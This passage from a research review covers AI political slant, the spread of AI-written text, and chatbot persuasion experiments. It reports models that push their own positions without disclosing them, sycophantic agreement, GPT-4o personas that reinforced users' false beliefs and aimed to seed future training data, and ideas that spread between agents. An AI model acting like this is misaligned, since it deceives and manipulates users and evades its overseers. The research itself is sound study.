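|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
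| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Grok opened every reply about cancelling student debt with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly reinforced the user's view, as training for approval would encourage. Claude and Muse usually declined to take a side, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%.

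Across all five subjects, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticised the user's view when the model had chosen the other side, compared with 16% when it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't mention having a view of its own. Claude disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none. All the models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy, although political bias is what companies test for.

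Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three open models. A simple classifier could use Ministral's activity on policy questions to predict which side the model would choose with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for guessing, even though its replies followed the user almost completely. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice of Ministral and Qwen but barely changed Muse's. At full strength, the intervention garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a half-strength version had a similar effect on its advice and left 96% of its replies readable.

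The researchers conclude that training determines how far a model's position steers the user. This is well supported for the open models but less certain for Grok, because Convovo noticed about 1,240 extra tokens in each of its requests to Grok 4.7 that it could neither read nor remove. If Grok 4.6 also received hidden text, instructions in that text, rather than training, could explain some of its behaviour. The study used one English template per type of request and no human users, so it measured slant in the advice, not the effect on anyone's opinion.

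### Ordered, tolerated and unchosen slants

The published prompts show that someone instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect" in July 2025. Chinese law also dictates how Chinese models answer questions about subversion. Grok's May episode came from an instruction too, but xAI says the person who gave it had no authority to do so. Whether an instruction was authorized doesn't change the answers users get, so it matters mainly for deciding who is responsible.

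The leftward lean that most tests find could have arisen without anyone choosing it, from the mix of text on the internet, the views of the people who rate answers, or training models to avoid offence. xAI's owner openly wanted the opposite, but its model was still the most left-wing in the 2025 study. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each company simply gives its model the owner's politics.

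A developer that measures a political slant and releases the model anyway has knowingly tolerated it, perhaps for good reasons, since correcting one answer can distort others. To prove that a developer did this, outsiders would need its pre-release test results and its decision. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results, but only from tests they designed. Public evidence can't establish whether xAI ordered the slant in Grok's Republican picks in October 2026, accepted it or hadn't noticed it.

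### Experiments with slanted assistants

In summer 2026, Velez and colleagues paid about 2,900 people to discuss social media with an assistant they had already been using for a few weeks. The assistant presented social media favourably to a randomly chosen half and weighed the pros and cons for the rest. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. These participants had to discuss the topic, whereas in the main experiment an assistant could argue its case only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of use in that experiment had a much smaller effect.

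Writing assistants can influence people who never ask for an opinion. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write about topics such as the death penalty and gave some of them slanted autocomplete suggestions. The attitudes of those who saw the suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and warning them about the bias, before or afterwards, didn't prevent this.

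In an earlier experiment, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans talk to politically biased models. Democrats who used a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions, especially if nobody had told them about the bias, according to Belshaw's *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT*. Republicans who used a model with a Democratic bias moved the other way. The oldest of these experiments, *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. A GPT-3-based assistant that favoured one answer changed both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

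In all four experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistant and chose the topic. Ordinary models lean less consistently, and Pradhan and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of unsteered conversation was too small to detect. The experiments therefore tell us more about what an owner could achieve by ordering a slant than about the effects of the slants that nobody chose in today's models.

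## Whether AI text is selected for its power to spread

Copying can select AI text without a developer choosing anything. Suppose a thousand people ask chatbots for a post about rising rents. The answers vary, and people publish the ones they like. Readers repeat some of these posts or paste them into their own chats, and ignore the rest. When developers next gather training text from the web, they collect more copies of whatever people repeated most.

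Small differences in how often phrases are copied add up. If each copy of one phrase leads to 1.2 new copies and each copy of another leads to one, the first will be about six times as common after ten rounds. El and Zou created a fast version of this process by training models on a simulated audience's choices. When text spreads among real readers, their choices affect models much later, if at all, and only by accident.

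This account assumes that people copy text fairly faithfully. Acerbi (2026) argues in *The cultural ecology of social media* that they mostly transform it. He cites a study of Facebook memes from 2009 to 2011, when users had to copy and paste text. One appeal about health care appeared in identical form more than 470,000 times, but on average 11% of a meme's copies differed from the original. Many changes were deliberate, such as jokes or versions for the other political side.

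Selection can still work with that many changes, but Acerbi's other objection is harder to answer. People post to look competent, show loyalty to a group or join a trend, and the spread of a text is often a by-product. A phrase that a chatbot overuses might therefore become common because it saves writers effort, even if readers don't like it.

### Whether AI posts reach more people

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. A detector scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The researchers compared posts by the same author so that differences in fame wouldn't distort the result. A post that scored 0.1 higher got 1.5% more reactions and comments, which would compound to about 16% over the whole scale.

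Most of this advantage came from ordinary features of the posts. Posts with more AI writing were longer, had fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. Ten such features accounted for 92% of the association between AI writing and engagement, and length alone for 60%. After the researchers controlled for these features, the AI score no longer predicted total engagement, though it still predicted slightly more comments. Someone who wrote longer posts by hand and left out the links might do about as well.

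Authors who increased their use of AI also gained 5.6% in engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often, which together imply about 17% more engagement in total. Those who reduced their use lost 6.4% in engagement per post. But people may turn to AI when they are working harder to build an audience, so AI may not have caused the gains. The study also provides little evidence about political posts, because the fifth of authors who used AI most wrote about politics in only 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used it least.

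AI images and videos seem to have a larger advantage, at least among misleading posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) counted a misinformation post as viral if its retweets, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month among images or among videos. The AI-generated share of viral image posts was 1.56 times the share of all image posts studied. For videos, the ratio was 1.25. If 10% of the misleading images were AI-generated, 15.6% of the viral ones would be. Pictures and videos with a false caption were slightly under-represented among viral posts. The study compared kinds of misinformation with each other, so it doesn't show that AI images spread further than honest photographs.

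On TikTok, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that people shared posts with AI-generated imagery about 1.15 times as often as other posts, whether or not they carried an AI label. The AI posts were also newer, which the researchers attribute to the technology being recent rather than to the algorithm favouring them. The study covered only the top 30 search results, so it missed the many AI videos that hardly anyone watched.

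Those failures matter less when content costs almost nothing to make. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) cites a Guardian report that News Corp Australia was producing 3,000 "local" AI stories a week. If one in a thousand spread widely, the company would still have three such stories a week. Mass production can therefore increase the total reach of AI content even if the typical item does worse than a human one. It also gives readers more variants to choose from.

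Platforms reward engagement from any source, so AI content can be selected for its power to spread even if they don't favour it. Acerbi describes how platforms show people their likes and views in real time, and how ranking systems decide who else sees a post. On TikTok, early engagement strongly predicts wider reach and account size matters little, so a new account full of AI videos can find a large audience. LinkedIn and Facebook rely more on existing connections. Creators who live on advertising or sponsorship have the strongest reason to copy what succeeded before, but it is hard to identify why a post succeeded. Statistical models of engagement typically explain no more than 10 to 20% of the variation between posts, so selection for any single trait is noisy.

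### What survives when models retell a text

Models also pass text to each other, for example when one summarises an article that another wrote. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested how this changes a text by playing the telephone game with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They gave the model a text and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then repeated this with each new version for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains for each text.

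One text was an invented news story about library renovations, with 26 facts in 195 words. About nine facts survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings. The city's name survived in every chain, while most quotes, percentages and hedges disappeared. Half of the hedges were gone after a single retelling. A reader could therefore learn the libraries' budget but not that a councillor expected it to grow.

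The retellings also became more alike in tone. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners started with assertiveness scores between 2.4 and 7.2 out of 10, and all ended near 4.4. Emotional texts lost much of their intensity. A text with three views on data privacy kept, on average, fewer than one of them. People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

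Nobody chose between competing versions in this experiment, so the changes show a model's defaults rather than selection. Those defaults may make a text less likely to spread, since people tend to share emotional posts more and Gemini toned the emotion down. Few real texts pass through 100 models, but the early losses suggest that even a short chain can remove a lot of doubt and disagreement.

### Spread and harm

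A meme's virality is how fast it spreads, and its virulence is how much it harms the people who carry it. A joke can reach millions and hurt nobody, while a delusion can ruin one person's life and never reach a second. Epidemiologists connect the two because a germ that disables people quickly has less time to infect others. A simple formula expresses this trade-off:

R = b(v) / (m + v)

R is the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces while the meme is still rare. The meme spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Harm, v, is the rate at which the meme's damage stops people from spreading it. People also stop for other reasons, such as boredom, at rate m. Each carrier passes the meme on at rate b(v), which may depend on how harmful the meme is. With rates measured per week, a carrier stays active for an average of 1 / (m + v) weeks, so R = b(v) / (m + v).

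Suppose that more harmful memes are also more gripping, with b = √v, and that m = 0.1:

| Harm (v) | Weeks active | New carriers (R) | R if spread no longer needs the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 8 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.26 | 6.32 |

People carry the mildest meme for eight weeks but seldom pass it on. The harshest spreads quickly, but people stop carrying it after two weeks. The one in between spreads most overall. These numbers are illustrative and have not been fitted to AI text.

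The last column describes a meme whose spread no longer depends on its carrier's health. Someone who posts a manifesto may break down the next day, but readers and the software that collects training data can still copy it. Harm to the author no longer shortens the time in which the meme can spread, so v drops out of the bottom of the formula and R becomes √v / m. The most harmful meme now has the highest R, but only because the example assumes that harm helps transmission. If harm did not affect b, all three memes would spread equally well.

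### Personas that spread through ChatGPT users

A possible case of a harmful AI meme appeared among GPT-4o users in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being. The chatbots took on personas, or characters, that wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Users posted the personas' manifestos on Reddit, campaigned for AI rights and founded forums. They also shared texts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. The stated purpose of many manifestos was to get these ideas into the training data of future models.

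Lopez found that such cases were almost absent before January 2025, rose suddenly at the start of April and declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. Nearly all of them began with ChatGPT. Because of the timing, Lopez suspected an update on 27 March more than the sycophantic one that OpenAI rolled back a month later.

Lopez found the cases by manually searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, had no count of the users who could have been affected, and couldn't see people who never posted. A thousand cases would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but the true number could be much larger. The lack of a comparison group also makes it hard to test Lopez's impression that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest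 in mysticism made people more susceptible.

Lopez considers most of the personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforced users' false beliefs. But most users did not become psychotic, and many seemed no worse off. A commenter on the post objected that the comparison with parasites ignores people's motives. Someone who believes that a conscious being needs help has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Selection could still be at work, because a belief that makes people post will spread better than one that doesn't. But to predict which memes will spread, researchers would have to study people's beliefs as well as the content of the texts.

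It's also unclear how much copying took place. Lopez thought that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find other people posting "their" insights. If GPT-4o tended to talk about spirals in long mystical conversations, thousands of people could have met the same persona without getting it from anyone else.

### Ideas that pass between AI agents

Researchers can distinguish copying from reliance on a common source more easily among AI agents (models that act on their own with tools), because they can read every message the agents send. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an idea and the aim of spreading it, then checked whether other agents adopted it. To produce the starting texts, they had a language model rewrite a pool of candidates over several generations, and kept those that spread best.

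In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy caught on with Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not with GPT-5.4 or two Claude models.

In another experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an idea lasted only if an agent had saved it in a file. If each meeting passes an idea on with probability p, the number of carriers tends to grow when each carrier meets more than 1/p others, or more than two if p = 0.5. Some ideas kept spreading at a steady rate over ten meetings while their content changed. Agents kept passing on a doctrine of American dominance, for example, but it lost its political content and became a remark about their dependence on the Linux operating system.

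Harmful ideas spread less here because models refused to adopt them, not because the carriers broke down. In the formula, b falls as v rises. Training models to refuse can therefore restore a penalty for harm even when no human carrier is involved. A short warning about self-spreading ideas also made agents almost completely immune to them, and the protection held when the researchers bred new texts to overcome it.

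Many of the bred texts contained the same talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance as Lopez's personas. To find out whether selection had produced these themes, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the successful texts with new ones that had gone through no selection. Resonance appeared in 22% of the successful texts and 29% of the new ones, and consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% and 96%. The themes therefore came largely from the tendencies of the model that wrote the texts. Removing them made the ideas spread somewhat less well on average, especially the harmful ones, so the themes may still help ideas spread a little.

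Outside the laboratory, the most famous example of AI culture was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, "Crustafarianism", and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting without human prompting. The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting them. By this measure, 15% of the agents with enough posts to classify looked autonomous and 55% looked human-influenced.

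None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with irregular timing, the platform's own design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed. Irregular timing suggests human involvement but doesn't prove it, since an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. Li also found that the content of a post faded quickly in the replies. In threads that people seemed to have started, only about 30% would remain after one level of reply (a half-life of 0.58 levels). In autonomous threads, about 38% would remain (a half-life of 0.72 levels). Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread self-copying ideas on Moltbook, but none was very successful.

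### Predictions from the study of parasites

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) applies the trade-off between harm and spread to the personas that Lopez described. The essay treats the underlying meme as the parasite and the persona as a symptom, so a kind and sincere persona could still belong to a harmful meme. It predicts that harm will depend on how the meme spreads. A persona in a long private relationship needs a user who can keep functioning. One that spreads through Reddit needs the user to function only long enough to post, and a dramatic breakdown might even attract attention. Spread through training data or directly between AIs doesn't require a healthy user.

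The essay makes four predictions, which the evidence so far supports only in part:

| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains suited to different routes appear by late 2026 | No good evidence of such strains |
| Features that help a meme spread persist, while decoration such as spirals changes | In experiments, the urge to spread outlasted the content, but the mystical themes kept recurring |
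| Memes evolve to evade countermeasures within months | In experiments, a short warning still worked against texts bred to overcome it |
| Cases divide into mild and severe, with fewer in between | No reliable data on how harm has changed |

The essay calls its first prediction probably the most falsifiable, and says that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. It also says that strains would take longer to appear if few people were affected, which may be what happened, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. But the theory isn't much use if memes disappear before they have time to evolve.

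A commenter on the essay replied that these patterns don't evolve by natural selection, because training shapes a model's behaviour and copying the finished model introduces no random changes for selection to act on. This is a good argument against models evolving, but the essay is about the evolution of text, which people do change and copy.

Another commenter offered a simpler explanation, that training for engagement or approval would teach a model to produce vaguely spiritual talk for users who respond to it. The commenter's evidence was that new cases seemed to stop appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone. Nobody has published a count, but this explanation fits the boom after an update and the apparently independent origins of the themes. If copying had been the main cause, the personas should have spread widely to other models, especially since Lopez found that most large models could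 sustain them. Selection may still have influenced which manifestos people shared.

There is also no documented case of popular posts from these personas influencing later models, although the personas' users tried to make this happen. It is possible in principle, because Waight and colleagues showed that state-coordinated media in training data can shift a model's answers. But a government's media system produced that text in bulk, so it didn't need readers to copy it to end up in the data.

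## How far conversations with AI move opinions in experiments

A text can spread widely without convincing anyone. What an experiment shows about AI's ability to change minds depends on the comparison group. If opinions on an issue move more after people discuss it with a chatbot than after a chat about cats, the chatbot had an effect. Showing that it persuades better than an expert requires comparing it with one, such as a champion debater.

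### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues followed their 2025 study of 19 models with four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, used the information prompt from the earlier study. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

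The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific users and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and, like the canvassers and tournament winners, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effects and AI's lead are in percentage points:

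| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points on average, and by slightly more in the experiment with the coached debaters, which is why the last row adds up to more. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human persuader. No individual human persuader clearly beat AI.

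The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

### Why AI won

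The debaters caught up only when the researchers slowed the AI down. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers therefore delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and told it to write shorter messages. Models follow word limits loosely, so each day the researchers set a new target:

target = (51 − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

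Here 51 is the average message length they wanted, in words, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the first 40% averaged 60 words per message, the rest had to average 45.

Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a plausible range of −1.7 to 1.6. The limited AI also needed 6.4 turns to have the same effect the debaters had in 4.7. AI's original lead therefore probably came from fitting more arguments into a conversation rather than from having better ones.

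The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the result of slowing the AI down. It also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that conversations citing more evidence weren't more persuasive, though they compared individual conversations rather than group averages.

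The experiments relied on live typing, which favors AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for an answer. A campaign worker with prepared replies would be faster, and a canvasser might be more persuasive on a doorstep. The experiments also paired strangers, so they don't show that AI would out-persuade a friend or a family doctor.

### Donations

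The fourth experiment measured donations because changing a rating costs participants nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding how much to give, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, while the control group had a conversation about something non-political. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

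Conversations with Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from conversations with canvassers. Because the donations came out of a £1 bonus, it is less likely that people merely gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But giving up a £1 bonus is easier than signing up for a monthly payment, and when the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

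### Candidates and a ballot measure

Most voters know more about a presidential candidate than about a policy proposal, which should make their opinions of the candidate harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Participants named the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, then discussed it with the chatbot over three rounds of messages. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

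People who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot finished 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked with the pro-Harris one, on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). The corresponding gaps were 10.0 points among 766 Canadians and 9.9 among 523 Poles who talked with the standard version of the chatbots. These figures compare people pulled in opposite directions, so one chatbot may have moved the average person only about half as far. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than average. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris.

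The same team found a much larger effect on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, probably because few people had thought much about it. Among 193 people without a strong view, those who talked with a chatbot supporting the measure and those who talked with one opposing it ended up 22.7 points apart. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. Results for obscure policies therefore don't reliably predict effects on presidential votes.

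Forbidding the chatbots to use facts and evidence cut the gap to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop. Withholding people's personal details made no clear difference in Poland.

In all three countries, chatbots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study. An AI model scored the accuracy of the US chatbots' messages, and it sometimes marked them down for being one-sided. It gave a passage praising Harris's transparency 0 out of 100, partly because it was "subjective and heavily biased". The scores therefore partly reflect one-sidedness as well as factual errors, though this affected messages for both candidates.

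### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

David Rand, a senior author of the election study, told Scientific American that the US result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. That comparison relied on earlier experiments with different participants. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots and video directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot, a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing the same case, or a placebo. The chatbots raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5.

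The comparison on the minimum wage is less certain, because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead took the effect of a similar video from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two studies' participants. Their estimate of the video's effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

These figures count people who switched to supporting a position, so they look larger than average movements on a 100-point scale. People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the advertisements. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, which take more than two minutes to read, not counting the time spent typing answers. The experiment compares a whole conversation with a whole advertisement. However, a campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who would never start a political chat.

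Claude models had the largest average effects in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, and Grok generally had the smallest. In November 2025, the effects ranged from 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 11.8 for Grok 4, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. But the order depended on the instructions, and GPT-5 was more persuasive than Claude when the researchers simply told both to persuade. All four models moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. Because the chatbots argued against each person's existing view, each direction was tested on different people, so this difference doesn't show that the models argue better for Democrats.

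### Conversation or a single message

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversations with AI were little more persuasive than written messages. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 try to change about 3,700 Americans' views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. Some people read a general message or one tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued its case or used motivational interviewing, a technique that leads people to find their own reasons to change.

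Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and no method clearly beat the general message. The interviews were often the least persuasive method and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points between methods, so they should have detected an advantage as large as the 2.9 points found for conversation with GPT-4o in the 2025 study of 19 models.

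The amount of information may explain the disagreement. Argyle's team found that the messages and the conversations used much the same core arguments, and that the interviews offered no new ones. In the 2025 study, the chatbots could add facts at every turn. If this explanation is right, conversation helps mainly because it leaves room for more claims. A single message can still persuade. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which such messages moved opinion, even on polarised issues such as an assault weapons ban.

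### Weakening and strengthening views

Whether AI polarises people depends partly on whether it can strengthen the views they already hold. For *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed GPT-4 to strengthen or weaken the views of 1,968 people in conversations about issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 could lower people's confidence in their views, but the researchers found no evidence that it could raise that confidence.

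Lin and colleagues found some strengthening of supporters' intention to vote. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking with the pro-Harris one, and Harris supporters showed a similar difference in the other direction. The difference was four to five points among supporters who weren't already certain to vote. However, the Canadian experiment found no significant effect on intention to vote, and the Polish experiment found an effect only among one candidate's supporters.

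The studies disagree partly because opinion scales have limits. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points but fall by 95, so a study of people with strong opinions will find weakening more easily than strengthening. The studies also measured different things, and a person can become more eager to vote without becoming more confident about housing policy. Experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain are further evidence that AI can strengthen views, at least compared with a chatbot that disagrees.

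### How long the effects last

Persuasive effects fade, but some studies have found traces weeks or months later:

| Study | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Up to 21 days | Lower confidence |
| The 2025 study of 19 models | One month | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect |
| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | More than a month | About 26% of the effect, indistinguishable from zero |
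| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

News reports gave a higher figure for the US experiment than the 26% in the table. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, for example, reported that a third of the effect remained. That figure compares each person's change right after the conversation with their change a month later. But people can change their minds for other reasons, such as spending several minutes thinking about an election, and those changes might last too. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and gives the 26%. That estimate is very uncertain because the original effect was small and fewer people took part in the follow-up.

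In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. If the effect had shrunk by 60% every month, as it roughly did in the first month of the 2025 study, only about 0.01% would have been left. This suggests that most of the effect disappears early and a small part lasts, though the two studies used different models and issues. After the same ten months, the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

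### Correcting false beliefs

Conversations with AI can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and they measured belief again two months later. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report that conversations tailored to each person's beliefs reduced false beliefs about stolen elections.

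These corrections depend on people trusting the chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of messages, arguing for economists' consensus without making up evidence. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A government or company that openly steers its chatbot might therefore make it worse at correcting errors.

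Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people whose AI partner made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied (the correlation was 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Whether such conversations leave people better informed therefore depends mostly on how accurate the model is and what it is instructed to do.

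### From paid studies to public opinion

These experiments share conditions that rarely occur together outside research. Most paid people to take part, and the researchers chose the policy, candidate or type of belief. Participants had to read the messages to complete the study, and they usually gave their opinions again within minutes. Many didn't know the chatbot was meant to persuade them. The Nature press release says that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions in the US experiment described it as neutral, and the researchers revealed its purpose only afterwards.

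Despite these limits, the experiments show that conversations with AI can change opinions. Participants were randomly assigned, so the results can't be explained by persuadable people choosing to talk with the chatbot, and effects that last for months are hard to explain as politeness towards researchers. Comparisons between AI and human persuaders are also fairly reliable, since both faced the same paid, attentive audience. The finding that AI is more persuasive than experts in live text chats is therefore better supported than any estimate of how far it would move public opinion.

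The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a campaign has to find people willing to talk and most of the effect may fade before they vote. A rough estimate is

average shift in the electorate = share reached × immediate effect × share remaining

Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have a long conversation with its chatbot, the conversation moves them by 10 points, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. That could matter in a very close race, but it is a fiftieth of the 10-point shift in the experiment. If the other side's chatbot reaches the same voters, some of the shift will cancel out.

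This estimate could be too low for people who talk with the same assistant every day, because they might hear an argument again before its effect has faded. They might also learn to ignore it. Experiments with only one conversation can't show which is more likely.

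## Persuasion by chatbots in everyday use

Velez and colleagues studied people who used the same assistant for three months, mostly to talk about whatever they liked. In summer 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and signed up 4,423 of them to a chatbot platform built for the study. It offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations, as commercial chatbots do, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to do small tasks with it, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

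### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction. One was a control group of 1,106, and the other was a group of 632 who had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

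The hidden instruction told the assistant to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural. If a mention in the last paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into many everyday conversations.

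Even so, basic income seldom came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, a share that would have taken 11 more weeks to reach at the earlier pace. Only 44% had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

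These are the effects, with plausible ranges in brackets:

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
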